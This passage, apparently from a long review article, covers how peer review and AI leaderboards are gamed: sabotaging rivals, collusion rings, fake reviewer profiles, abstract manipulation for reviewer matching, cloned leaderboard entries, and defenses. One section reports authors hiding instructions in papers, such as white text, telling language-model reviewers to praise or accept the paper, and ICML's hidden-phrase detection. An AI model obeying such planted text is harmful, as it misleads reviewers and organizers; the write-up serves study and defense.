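*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested whether people act on this incentive. In a laboratory, 144 participants played a simplified version of scientific publishing. In each round, they drew an image on a computer, submitted it to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Artists and reviewers were anonymous to one another. Images with high scores went on display and earned their artists money.

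In one experiment, artists reviewed one another's images for exhibitions. In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed amount, so another artist's success did not reduce the reviewer's reward. In the competitive condition, the successful artists shared the reward. *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti's account of the experiment in The Conversation, reports that some reviewers in the competitive condition deliberately gave low scores to images competing for the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers in that condition also agreed with one another less.

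To find out how this affected the exhibitions, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings of the images from 620 people outside the laboratory. Competition made the images more varied and innovative, but not significantly more creative on average. Reviewers rejected more images under competition, yet the displayed ones were no better, because many of the additional images rejected were good.

The game left out some restraints on real reviewers, such as having to justify a score in writing to an area chair who may know the subject. But the stakes were far lower than those in a scientist's career, so we can't tell from the experiment how common the behavior is at conferences.

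### Rankings are harder to game than scores

When reviewers give scores, as they did in the art game, cheating is simple. A reviewer who cares only about winning should give everyone else the lowest score. If reviewers have to rank entries instead, somebody must come first, so a dishonest reviewer has to decide whom to help.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, studied how people handle that choice. They asked 55 students in a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University to play a 20-player game. Each player had a number from 1 to 20, representing the quality of their work, and saw the numbers of four others. Players ranked those four, and the Borda count combined the rankings. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings, so the experiment shows how people cheat but not how often they do it.

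In the first round, about half the students reversed the true order. This gains nothing on average, because it helps a student with a strong entry by pushing down other strong ones but makes a student with a weak entry promote close rivals. By the fourth round, nearly all the students had found a better strategy. They ranked the other entries by distance from their own, with the closest last. For example, a student with a 10 who saw a 16, a 12, a 7 and a 2 would put the 2 first, then the 16, the 7 and the 12. The 12 loses two points compared with an honest ranking, and the 2 is too far behind for the extra points to matter.

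Stelmakh and colleagues also designed a statistical test for this kind of cheating. It adds up how much each reviewer's ranking helped that reviewer's own entry, compared with a random ranking, then repeats the calculation many times with the authors' names shuffled. If the real total favors the authors more than about 95% of the shuffled totals do, the group has probably been cheating. An honest group would fail the test at most 5% of the time.

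| Round | Cheating detected, with honest rankings for comparison | Cheating detected, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

A course instructor, for example, could provide the honest rankings. Without them, the test has to compare each ranking with those of the other students, who were also cheating. The students played against honest bots in the first four rounds and against one another in the fifth. The researchers attribute the test's poor result in the fifth round to bad luck in who judged whom, since the test did better in simulations that assigned the judges differently.

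Conferences would have trouble using the test because it relies on organizers assigning entries to reviewers at random, whereas conferences match papers to reviewers by topic. The test also needs impartial rankings for comparison, which few conferences have. It can't identify individual cheaters, but Stelmakh and colleagues regard this as an advantage because nobody faces a personal accusation.

### Do real reviewers mark down their rivals?

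*An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias* analyzed 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters submitted to a professional society's annual conferences. Reviewers who had submitted posters gave lower ratings than reviewers who had not. Deliberately marking down rivals would produce this pattern, but so would overconfidence. Most people think they are better than average, and reviewers with an inflated opinion of their own posters will tend to find other people's disappointing.

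Unfairly low scores for rivals did not appear to be a widespread problem in a recent German trial, according to Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* The Volkswagen Foundation, which funds research, had both a panel and the applicants judge the same 140 proposals. It left outlying scores out of each proposal's average, which limits the effect of one hostile reviewer but also discards the score of a reviewer who honestly disagrees with the others.

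The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, with three in common. Random picks would have had less than one in common on average, so the two groups agreed somewhat, but not much. We can't attribute the difference to self-interest, because two panels of disinterested experts might also have disagreed. The applicants' reviews took six weeks, and the panel's took 13 to 14 weeks.

### Splitting the entrants into groups

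Organizers can remove the incentive to mark down rivals instead of trying to catch people who do it. An impartial mechanism is a protocol in which a participant's judgments of others cannot affect that participant's own result. The simplest kind is the partition method:

1. Divide the entrants into groups at random.
2. Decide in advance how many places each group will get.
3. Have each group judge only the entries of another group.
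4. Fill each group's places with its own top-rated entries.

Each group needs its own fixed number of places. If the groups competed for the same places, reviewers could still help themselves by giving everyone in the other group low marks.

The four papers from the earlier example can be split into two groups of two in three ways, and each group has one place. Suppose everyone now judges correctly that A is best, followed by B, C and D.

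| Groups | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | A and C |
| A and C, B and D | A and B |
| A and D, B and C | A and B |

No author can gain by lying, but one time in three the two best papers fall in the same group and B loses its place to C. In a large contest, a much smaller share of the best papers would lose their places. With 100 papers, 20 places and two equal groups, between one and two of the best 20 papers would miss out on average. With 1,000 papers and 200 places, about five of the best 200 would. These would mostly be papers near the cutoff, where reviewers often disagree anyway.

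A cleverer rule can't avoid the problem entirely. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied groups whose members name the people they support and choose winners from among themselves. They proved that no rule without an element of chance can both be strategyproof and guarantee that the winners have even a small fixed fraction of the support that the most popular members have.

An example with two people and one prize shows why. If only one of them has the other's support, a reasonable rule must give that person the prize. Now suppose that Ann and Bob support each other and the rule picks Ann. Bob can win by withdrawing his support for Ann, because he is then the only one with support. If the rule picks Bob, Ann can do the same. Alon and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing people into groups at random. Their method guarantees the winners at least a quarter of the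 maximum possible support on average, and close to all of it when there are many winners.

Grouping is harder at conferences, because papers can have several authors and authors can submit several papers. Two papers that share an author must go in the same group, or that author would judge papers that compete with one of their own. If a co-author has a third paper, it must join the group too, along with any other papers by its authors. In a field where many people work together, these links can put most of the conference's papers in a single group, leaving hardly anyone to judge them.

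*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and Shi, 2018) adapts the partition method to this situation. This version is strategyproof and also satisfies unanimity, which roughly means that the result respects judgments on which all the reviewers agree. It works only if the links between authors leave enough separate clusters of papers. Xu and colleagues found enough clusters at ICLR, a major AI conference, but ICLR has grown enormously since, so the links may now be too dense. Organizers could break some of them by not letting the best-connected authors review, since people who don't judge can't manipulate the result, but the conference would lose some of its most experienced reviewers. Xu and colleagues also proved that under various stronger requirements, no method can be both strategyproof and efficient.

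The partition method has other drawbacks. With two groups, about half the specialists on a narrow subject will be in the same group as any given paper on it, so they can't review it. Stelmakh and colleagues add that impartial methods use the reviews less efficiently and that reviewers may put in less effort. A reviewer whose judgments can't affect their own result has less reason to care about them.

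Despite these drawbacks, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, uses separate pools for fellowships in which applicants review one another. UKRI (2025) told applicants they would not compete against the people whose proposals they reviewed. It also avoids having two applicants from the same institution review each other. Applicants in different pools can still trade favors. The AI society AAAI plans to audit reviews by pairs of people who reviewed each other's work for its 2027 conference, according to a letter from AAAI (2026).

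### Rewarding reviewers who agree with the majority

In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for telescope time. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), he and Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, proposed that the applicants assess one another's applications. Their scheme would keep all the applicants in one pool and reward them for judging well.

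Each applicant would receive a small number of proposals from the same field and rank them as they thought astronomers in general would, whatever their own preferences. Anyone who failed to do so would have their own proposal rejected. A version of the Borda count would combine the rankings into one list. Applicants whose rankings came close to that list would then move up it a little, and those whose rankings were far off would move down. Merrifield and Saari measured the agreement like this:

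Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / (largest possible sum)

Reviewers are scored from 0, for reversing the combined list, to 1, for matching it exactly. In a simulation with 100 applicants, Merrifield and Saari assumed that 85% of the reviewers were competent, 10% ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed the order. The score separated these types fairly well. Merrifield and Saari suggested moving applicants up if their reviewing scored above 0.6 and down if it scored below 0.3, by at most ten places.

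The Carnegie Mellon students' favorite strategy would do badly under these rules. For the student with a 10, the honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2, and the dishonest one is 2, 16, 7, 12. The ranks differ by 1 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 6 out of a possible 8, so Q is 0.25. If the other reviewers are honest, the student could fall as many as ten places by trying to harm one close rival. A more careful cheater could mark down a single rival by one place, swapping the 12 and the 7. The ranks would then differ by only 2, for a Q of 0.75, which is still high enough to earn the bonus.

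The main objection is that the bonus rewards guessing the majority view. A reviewer who sees promise in a risky idea will rank it low if others are likely to. Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that this could push the process toward "conservative mediocrity". They reply that organizers could tell all applicants to favor exciting, speculative proposals. Reviewers would then expect others to rank such proposals highly and would do the same.

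The reply works only if reviewers believe the others will follow the instruction and can guess which speculative ideas the others will like. It doesn't help a reviewer who knows something the others don't, for instance that another team did the same research in 1982. Merrifield and Saari suggest having experts check the successful proposals for such problems at the end. This would catch bad proposals the majority liked but wouldn't rescue good ones it had missed.

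### Trials with research grants and telescopes

The US National Science Foundation tried the idea in 2013 in a sensor research program. It randomly assigned proposals to applicants, who ranked them. The foundation does not seem to have published an evaluation, so we know little about whether the method worked there. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar pilot in 2016, and *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) notes that its results were not published either.

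In 2014 the Gemini Observatory asked Canadian astronomers applying for telescope time to rank one another's proposals, alongside the regular committee's review. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the two sets of results, although the trial did not include the proposals that the committee liked best. Gemini then had applicants rank one another in a program with at most 10% of its telescope time.

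The largest test is at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile that receives about 1,700 proposals a year and can accept only a small fraction. Since 2021, most applicants have had to name a member of their team to rank ten other proposals, or have their own rejected. ALMA adopted Merrifield and Saari's penalty for not reviewing, but not their bonus for agreeing with the majority. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 reviews. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five rounds under this system with eight under the old one, in which each panel of experts assessed about 100 proposals.

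The overall patterns were similar under both systems, including which regions and types of project tended to rank well. Applicants also disagreed with one another only slightly more than panel members had before discussing the proposals. Because competition reduced agreement in the art game, this small difference is some evidence against widespread sabotage. It isn't conclusive, because panel members may have had proposals of their own, and ALMA started hiding applicants' names when it changed the system.

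ALMA's applicants also have little to gain from sabotage. A reviewer who pushed all ten assigned proposals below their own would rise by at most ten places out of about 1,600, and one low rank among the ten a proposal receives usually won't push it down that far. Proposals compete mainly with others from the same region, which makes the relevant field smaller, but a reviewer still judges a far smaller share of it than the students, who judged four of their 19 rivals.

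Honest disagreement has a much larger effect. According to ALMA, about 26% of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. If reviewers had ranked at random, the figure would have been 41%. When reviewers disagree this much, a bonus for agreeing with the majority would depend heavily on luck, and a reviewer who put a strong rival last would hardly stand out.

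Careless reviewing may be a bigger problem than sabotage. When ALMA's reviewers rated one another's comments in 2025, they judged 10% to be low quality. Each applicant receives ten reviews, so about 65% of applicants can expect at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing may be part of the reason, since people who would rather decline have little motivation to review well.

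## How do authors rig peer review, and can it be detected?

At a large conference, getting a friend to review your paper helps much more than giving a rival's paper a low score, because each paper has only about three to six reviewers. A collusion ring is a group of authors who secretly arrange to review and favor one another's papers.

### What is known about real rings?

In 2021, a computer scientist who had helped organize several large AI conferences gave the best-known description of a ring. The members told one another the titles of their papers, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote what. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those who were assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews. Members occasionally emailed threats to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some changed their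 displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

This account is secondhand, since its author relied on the program chairs who had investigated. It doesn't name the conference or the people involved. It is reasonable evidence that the ring existed, but it doesn't show how common rings are.

Bidding is an obvious target because it strongly influences who reviews which paper. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) quotes figures from AAAI's 2021 conference. Reviewers had bid for 77.4% of the papers they received, and the organizers estimated that 79.3% of those matches might not have happened without the bid. If so, bids decided about 61% of all assignments.

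Official investigations have confirmed some cases. One investigation, into the computer architecture conference ISCA 2019, followed allegations that surfaced after a graduate student's death. *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports that ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, found that several people had broken its publication rules and imposed penalties ranging from warning letters to a 15-year ban. According to Retraction Watch's *After grad student suicide, misconduct findings, university suspends professor* (2021), the findings included a breach of the review process and the coercion of a co-author, but ACM keeps the names of people it disciplines confidential.

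*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report of another ACM case, in which investigators found reviewers and authors bidding on and pushing for one another's papers. ACM SIGARCH, the society's computer architecture group, has also reported allegations, unproven when it announced them, that people at other conferences asked for support for papers under review.

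### Fake reviewers

Some authors have tried to rig peer review without an accomplice by posing as reviewers. OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, investigated several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that its staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. The dishonest authors signed up under the names and publication records of real researchers, then tried to get assigned to their own papers. Some created several profiles to improve their chances.

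Requiring a university email address would have stopped almost none of the 94 profiles. All had addresses verified through an emailed link, 92 at reputable universities and two at the domains of defunct institutions. Such a rule would also shut out honest reviewers who have no institutional address. Shah and colleagues suggest checking that reviewers control the accounts from which they published the papers they list, and having established researchers vouch for newcomers.

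Conferences can bar offenders from publishing or report them to their employers. But many reuse their reviewer lists from year to year, so a fake reviewer who goes unnoticed may keep getting invitations.

### Can organizers find a ring from its bids?

Banks and online shops catch some fraud by looking for groups of accounts that deal with one another unusually often. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested whether the same approach could find collusion rings. They used two sets of bids. One contained real bids by 596 reviewers on 526 papers at AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, although they had to reconstruct who had written which paper. The other contained simulated bids, but the 2,483 computer scientists and 2,446 papers were real.

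The researchers assumed that all the original bids were honest. They picked reviewers at random to act as the ring, added bids by these reviewers on each other's papers, and ran several detection algorithms. They scored each algorithm by dividing the number of ring members it flagged by the number of people who were in the ring, flagged, or both. If a ring has ten members and an algorithm flags 15 people, including six of the ten, its score is 6/19, or 32%.

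When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm averaged an overlap of only 31%. Larger rings were easier to find. The table gives the results for TellTail, an algorithm that had previously detected fake followers on Twitter. Here, a link runs from one member to another if the first bid on at least one of the second's papers.

| Ring | Overlap, real bids | Overlap, simulated bids |
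|---|---|---|
| 10 members, all possible links | 2% | 3% |
| 16 members, all possible links | 96% | 96% |
| 16 members, 80% of possible links | 2% | 18% |
| 24 members, 80% of possible links | 100% | 99% |

TellTail identified a ring of 16 almost perfectly when every member bid to review every other member's work, but usually missed it when the members left out a fifth of those bids. Real rings could easily be smaller than 16, and their members know that organizers look at bids.

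Small rings are hard to find because honest colleagues bid in much the same way. People who work on the same narrow subject want to review papers on it, and they write most of those papers. In the simulated bids, the researchers found 54 groups of eight honest reviewers in which everyone had bid for everyone else's papers. In the AAMAS bids, they counted about 300,000 groups of ten with at least 80% of the possible links. These groups overlap heavily, so they involve far fewer than three million people, but an organizer who investigated every group would still mostly be investigating honest colleagues.

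A few of the AAMAS reviewers assumed to be honest may have been colluding, but this is unlikely to explain so many groups. Reviewers could keep their bids out of the dataset, and colluders had good reason to.

Rings that escaped detection got many of the assignments they wanted. With the AAMAS bids, up to 30% of the colluders' papers went to at least one other member of the ring, and up to 54% of the colluders had a paper reviewed by another member. With the simulated bids, the maximums were 24% and 35%. The study didn't estimate how many more papers would be accepted as a result, and one friendly reviewer out of three can't always persuade the others.

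These results don't rule out detection by other means, because the algorithms used only bids, authorship and declared conflicts. Jecmen and colleagues suggest also using reviewers' publications, since a reviewer who bids for a paper far from their own field looks more suspicious than a specialist who bids for the same paper. That would probably help less against a ring of close colleagues, whose bids would all be for papers in their own field.

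Organizers could also look for individuals who bid oddly, but colluders can adjust to that too. In the 2022 study, students at Carnegie Mellon University bid in a mock conference, first honestly and then as colluders who knew the program chairs were watching for suspicious bids. Of the 31 who completed the second round, 14 bid for exactly three papers, the number each reviewer would receive, whereas honest reviewers usually bid for more. Most colluders also bid for a few papers outside their group, and 19 of the 31 said they had coordinated with other members. AAAI has required a minimum number of positive bids from each reviewer, which makes it harder to target a single paper. But a colluder can meet the minimum by bidding on papers other reviewers are likely to take.

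### Is it safer to ignore bids?

Some conferences, including CVPR, a large computer vision conference, no longer ask reviewers to bid on submissions. Instead, they match submissions to reviewers whose past papers are similar. Many organizers considered this safe because reviewers can't easily change what they have already published.

Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, showed that it is not. They studied SPECTER, a widely used program that turns the title and abstract of a paper into a list of 768 numbers. For a submission with list p and a past paper with list q, the similarity is

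similarity = (p · q) / (|p| × |q|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' lengths. The more alike two papers are in subject, the closer the result should be to 1.

A colluding author and reviewer can influence both lists. Many conferences let reviewers choose which past papers represent them, so the reviewer can keep only the one closest to the author's submission. The author can then add themes and words from that paper to the new abstract. Hsieh and colleagues simulated this with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, using a language model to rewrite the abstracts.

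| Reviewer's original rank for the paper | Reached first place | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 90% | 98% |
| 101st | 74% | 93% |
| 501st | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001st | 48% | 67% |

OpenReview treats reviewers ranked below 100th for similarity to a paper as having no similarity to it, so a reviewer ranked 101st would almost never be assigned that paper without manipulation. By choosing which past paper to list, and without changing the abstract, such a reviewer reached the top five in 41% of cases. Reaching the top five makes assignment likely but not certain, because the software also has to find reviewers for every other paper.

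The researchers worried that a language model might produce abstracts no careful author would submit, so they edited 25 by hand, keeping them coherent and faithful to the papers. The colluding reviewer still rose from 101st place to the top five in 92% of cases.

Honest reviewers would have trouble catching this. In a separate experiment, 58 researchers skimmed papers whose abstracts a language model had manipulated or only paraphrased. They judged 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrased ones. None of the researchers suspected cheating, although they hadn't been told to look for it. An author accused of manipulation could plausibly blame bad writing.

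Averaging a submission's similarity to each of a reviewer's past papers, instead of using the highest value, would make this manipulation harder. If one of ten past papers has a similarity of 0.95 and the other nine have 0.60, the highest value is 0.95 and the average is 0.635. When reviewers couldn't choose which papers to list, rewriting the abstract moved 49% of reviewers ranked 101st into the top five if the software used the highest value, and 32% if it used the average. In *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a shorter account of the research, Hsieh and colleagues report that only 19% reached the top five when every profile had to contain ten papers, even though reviewers could choose the ten.

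Both changes make some honest matches worse. A scientist who has just changed fields may have only one relevant paper, and averaging it with nine old ones hides their expertise. Hsieh and colleagues suggest a compromise between the average and the maximum, such as the 75th percentile. OpenReview has since introduced safeguards based on their findings, and a major AI conference has used them.

### Leaving assignments partly to chance

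If organizers can't tell who is colluding, they can still make collusion less reliable. The 2020 study by Jecmen and colleagues proposes a cap on the chance that any given reviewer gets any given paper. Instead of choosing the best assignment outright, the software first chooses a probability for every pair of reviewer and paper. It looks for the probabilities that maximize

expected quality = sum of (similarity × probability) over all pairs

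No probability may exceed the cap. If each paper needs three reviewers, the probabilities for each paper must add up to three, and the probabilities for each reviewer may not add up to more than their workload. The software then randomly draws an assignment according to these probabilities.

With a cap of one half, a reviewer who manipulates bids and similarity scores perfectly still gets the target paper at most half the time. The cap also protects authors from reviewers who try to get a paper in order to reject it. It also lets a conference publish its similarity scores and software without revealing who reviewed what, because nobody can reconstruct the random assignment.

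Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A cap of one half kept 90.8% of the total similarity of the best ordinary assignment. Similarity is only a rough guide to expertise, so reviews would not necessarily be 9.2% worse. AAAI used the method for part of its 2022 assignment, and Hsieh and colleagues report that real conferences have found the loss in match quality to be very small.

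Capping the probability that any one reviewer is assigned to a paper works best against a single dishonest reviewer. If a paper has three reviewers and the cap is one half, six colluders at the top of the list could fill all three places. Six is a lot of accomplices to recruit, but someone who can create fake profiles doesn't need to recruit them.

To make this harder, the software can sort reviewers into groups, such as by institution, and never assign two people from the same group to one paper. In the ICLR data, adding this rule with groups of 15 did not reduce similarity any further. Jecmen and colleagues formed the groups at random, though, and people at the same institution often share a specialty, so separating them could reduce similarity more. The rule also doesn't stop a ring whose members are at different universities. Organizers could instead list particular pairs of people to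 keep apart, but finding the best assignment is then NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

Another approach is to forbid review cycles. In the shortest cycle, two authors review each other's papers. In a cycle of three, Ann reviews Bob's paper, Bob reviews Carol's and Carol reviews Ann's. Everyone in a cycle can trade favorable reviews without outside help. Ordinary assignment software typically produces many short cycles by accident, so finding one is not evidence of collusion.

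Forbidding cycles is also NP-hard, even in some greatly simplified cases, such as when every author is qualified to review every paper, but organizers don't need a perfect solution. Computer scientists have proved that assignments without short cycles always exist in some realistic settings. They used the proof to design a fast method that found excellent assignments in their experiments. At its 2021 conference, AAAI banned the shortest cycles and required each paper's reviewers to come from different regions.

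A ban on cycles also prevents honest specialists from reviewing each other's work, which matters most in tiny fields. The ban covers only favors within one conference, so Ann can give Bob's paper a good review this year and he can return the favor at a different conference next year. It also misses fake reviewers who have no paper of their own, because they never form a cycle.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

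In 2025 some authors tried to influence reviews without knowing who the reviewers were. They hid instructions in their papers, for example in white text on a white background, for any language model that a reviewer might use. In July, after *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice, Lin found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). In most, the instructions were to give only a positive review or to recommend acceptance. Three included a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

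Eighteen is a very small number, but it's a minimum, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin searched four other preprint sites and found no hidden instructions.

The trick's success depends on how the reviewer uses the model. Lin cites research in which planted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, planted instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

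Some authors said they were setting a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't find this convincing, because an author could set a trap without asking for praise, for instance by telling the model to review a different paper. That would expose the reviewer without helping the author. Lin classes the practice as questionable research rather than outright misconduct, partly because many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that some authors copied them without much thought.

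ICML, another major AI conference, was stricter. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it ruled that hiding an instruction to get a favorable review is scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. It compared hiding such an instruction to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. It allowed hidden text meant only to detect AI use.

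ICML's 2026 rules, in *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid any attempt to manipulate a language model with text in a paper. ICML can respond by rejecting all of an author's submissions, even if some co-authors didn't know about the attempt. It also keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may share that list with other conferences and journals.

ICML then used hidden text itself. For 2026 it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. Nobody who strongly preferred to use a model had to accept the ban. The organizers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. It told any language model to include in the review two phrases chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest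 reviewer would almost never use both phrases by chance.

The organizers found and deleted 795 reviews that contained the phrases, about 1% of the total. The reviews came from 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were authors nominated to review in return for having a paper reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers that listed them as the nominated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. A person checked every case, and the organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

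The true number of violations was probably higher. The hidden text caught only reviewers who gave a model the whole file and pasted its answer into the review, and the method was publicly known for most of the review period. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests.

The result also suggests that the authors' trick could have worked. At least 795 reviews contained text from a model that had followed an instruction hidden in the paper. Getting a model to add two phrases is easier than getting it to praise bad work, but these reviewers evidently left the phrases in, and may not have checked the model's opinions carefully either.

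Organizers who hide text in papers can also cast suspicion on innocent authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that some NeurIPS reviewers noticed such text, and the organizers had to tell them not to penalize the papers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the method a "poor mechanism" that doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defended it as "viable and feasible".

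Banning reviewers from using AI doesn't rule out manipulation by hidden text if conferences use AI themselves. AAAI's 2026 conference gave every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human ones. Lin recommends that conferences screen papers by comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the page. Any text that appears only in the file deserves a closer look.

### What happened when reviewers lost their anonymity?

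On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's total. By the next morning, a commenter had publicly identified reviewers on 600 papers.

The leak came while authors and reviewers were discussing the papers and reviewers could still change their scores. According to ICLR, people tried to arrange collusion between authors and reviewers, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered several of them bribes. Some people reportedly knew about the bug from 11 November, so some of the pressure could have started more than two weeks earlier.

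ICLR froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and reset all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion. This undid any changes reviewers had made under pressure, but also those they had made because an author had answered a criticism well. The new area chairs had to read the discussions and judge how they would have ended. Starting again with new reviewers would have avoided this problem, but ICLR thought the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences.

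ICLR later reported in a retrospective that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. This suggests that the overall standard held, but individual papers could still have gained or lost from the reset. ICLR banned members of its community who took part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. OpenReview banned the person who collected the names.

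The same bug did much less harm at ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles papers for conferences on language technology. Nearly all its reviews were already final, so *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) concluded that only a few late ones could have been influenced. Reviewers can still face retaliation after a decision, which is one reason ACL, the society behind those conferences, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked names.

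Anonymity protects honest reviewers from strangers who want to bribe or threaten them. It does little against a collusion ring, whose members tell one another which papers are theirs. It can even help the ring, because the other reviewers can't see that a paper's strongest supporter is a friend of its author.

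## Which entry and scoring rules remove the reward for gaming?

Most of the defenses so far try either to catch people who game a contest or to make gaming harder. Organizers can also write rules that remove the benefit of gaming, as the partition method does for reviewers who would like to mark down their rivals.

### Entering the same model several times

Suppose ten developers have equally good models and each enters one. Luck decides who comes first, so each developer has a 1 in 10 chance. If one of them enters five copies, there are 14 equal entries, and five belong to that developer. Its chance of winning rises to 5 in 14, or 36%, while everyone else's falls to 7%. With n developers, one of whom enters k copies, that developer's chance is

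chance of winning = k / (k + n − 1)

At ICML 2026, Hays and colleagues presented a proof that entering clones can help a competitor under Arena's scoring method even if voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Luck alone is enough for these clones to help, which was not true of the copies that Fleisig and colleagues added to a leaderboard.

A clone gives its developer another chance at a lucky score. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which shifts all the scores a little and may help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues show that the extra chance outweighs the shift when there are enough models and votes, and when the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on some leaderboard its developer cares about, such as the one for open models.

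Hays and colleagues estimated how much cloning would help on the real site by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality. They added one to five clones of one model at a time and simulated the votes. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. The models that gained most had many close rivals. Cloning helped much less on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The best models also gained little, since a model that never falls below third place can rise by at most two.

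### Making developers choose in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model may score above one that its developer ranked higher. Arena would calculate the scores as usual and then correct them:

corrected score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its developer placed above it

Suppose a developer enters two clones, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1,490 and B scores 1,510, B's score is lowered to 1,490 because B can't finish above A. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,490, both scores stand. The developer's best score is therefore always A's score, which averages 1,500, the same as a single entry would. Without the rule, the developer's best score would be 1,510 in both cases.

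Arena would not need to identify clones, which can be difficult because a company can alter a copy slightly and Arena may not be able to inspect a proprietary model's internals.

The rule doesn't remove the gain completely, because each clone is still a new opponent for the other models. In a large contest, the most a developer could gain over entering each model once shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve this limit. The limit holds whatever order the developers submit. In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average, although a few models still rose by about two places.

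If developers rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In simulations, it also brought the rankings closer to the true order, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. This advantage disappeared only when the developers' own rankings were very inaccurate.

But the rule can hurt honest developers. Suppose a company has two different models that are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The model it ranks second will score about 6 points too low on average, because when the first model scores low by chance, that counts against both.

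This gives some developers a reason to misrank their models. Imagine a company with a closed model and a slightly weaker open one. Neither can lead the overall leaderboard, but the open model might lead the open-model leaderboard. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will pull down the open one. The company can prevent this by ranking the open model first.

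Hays and colleagues suggest two variants. In one, Arena would apply the correction separately on each leaderboard, so a closed model could not affect the ranking of open models. A developer that enters each model once would then have no reason to misrank its models, however few votes there are. But two leaderboards could rank the same two models in opposite orders. In the other variant, Arena would apply the correction only where the margins of error overlap, so a developer's wrong ranking would stop mattering once the votes had clearly separated its models. Developers could also use private tests to learn which of their models is better, as long as Arena discarded those votes before the public contest.

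A developer can still benefit from clones by entering them one at a time. It could enter one, look at the score, add another and rank the new one first, and continue until a clone scored well by chance. The correction also compares only models from the same developer, so a company could avoid it by entering a clone under another name. And the correction doesn't affect the lasting gain from best-of-N selection, as long as the developer ranks its best variant first.

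### Asking authors to rank their own papers

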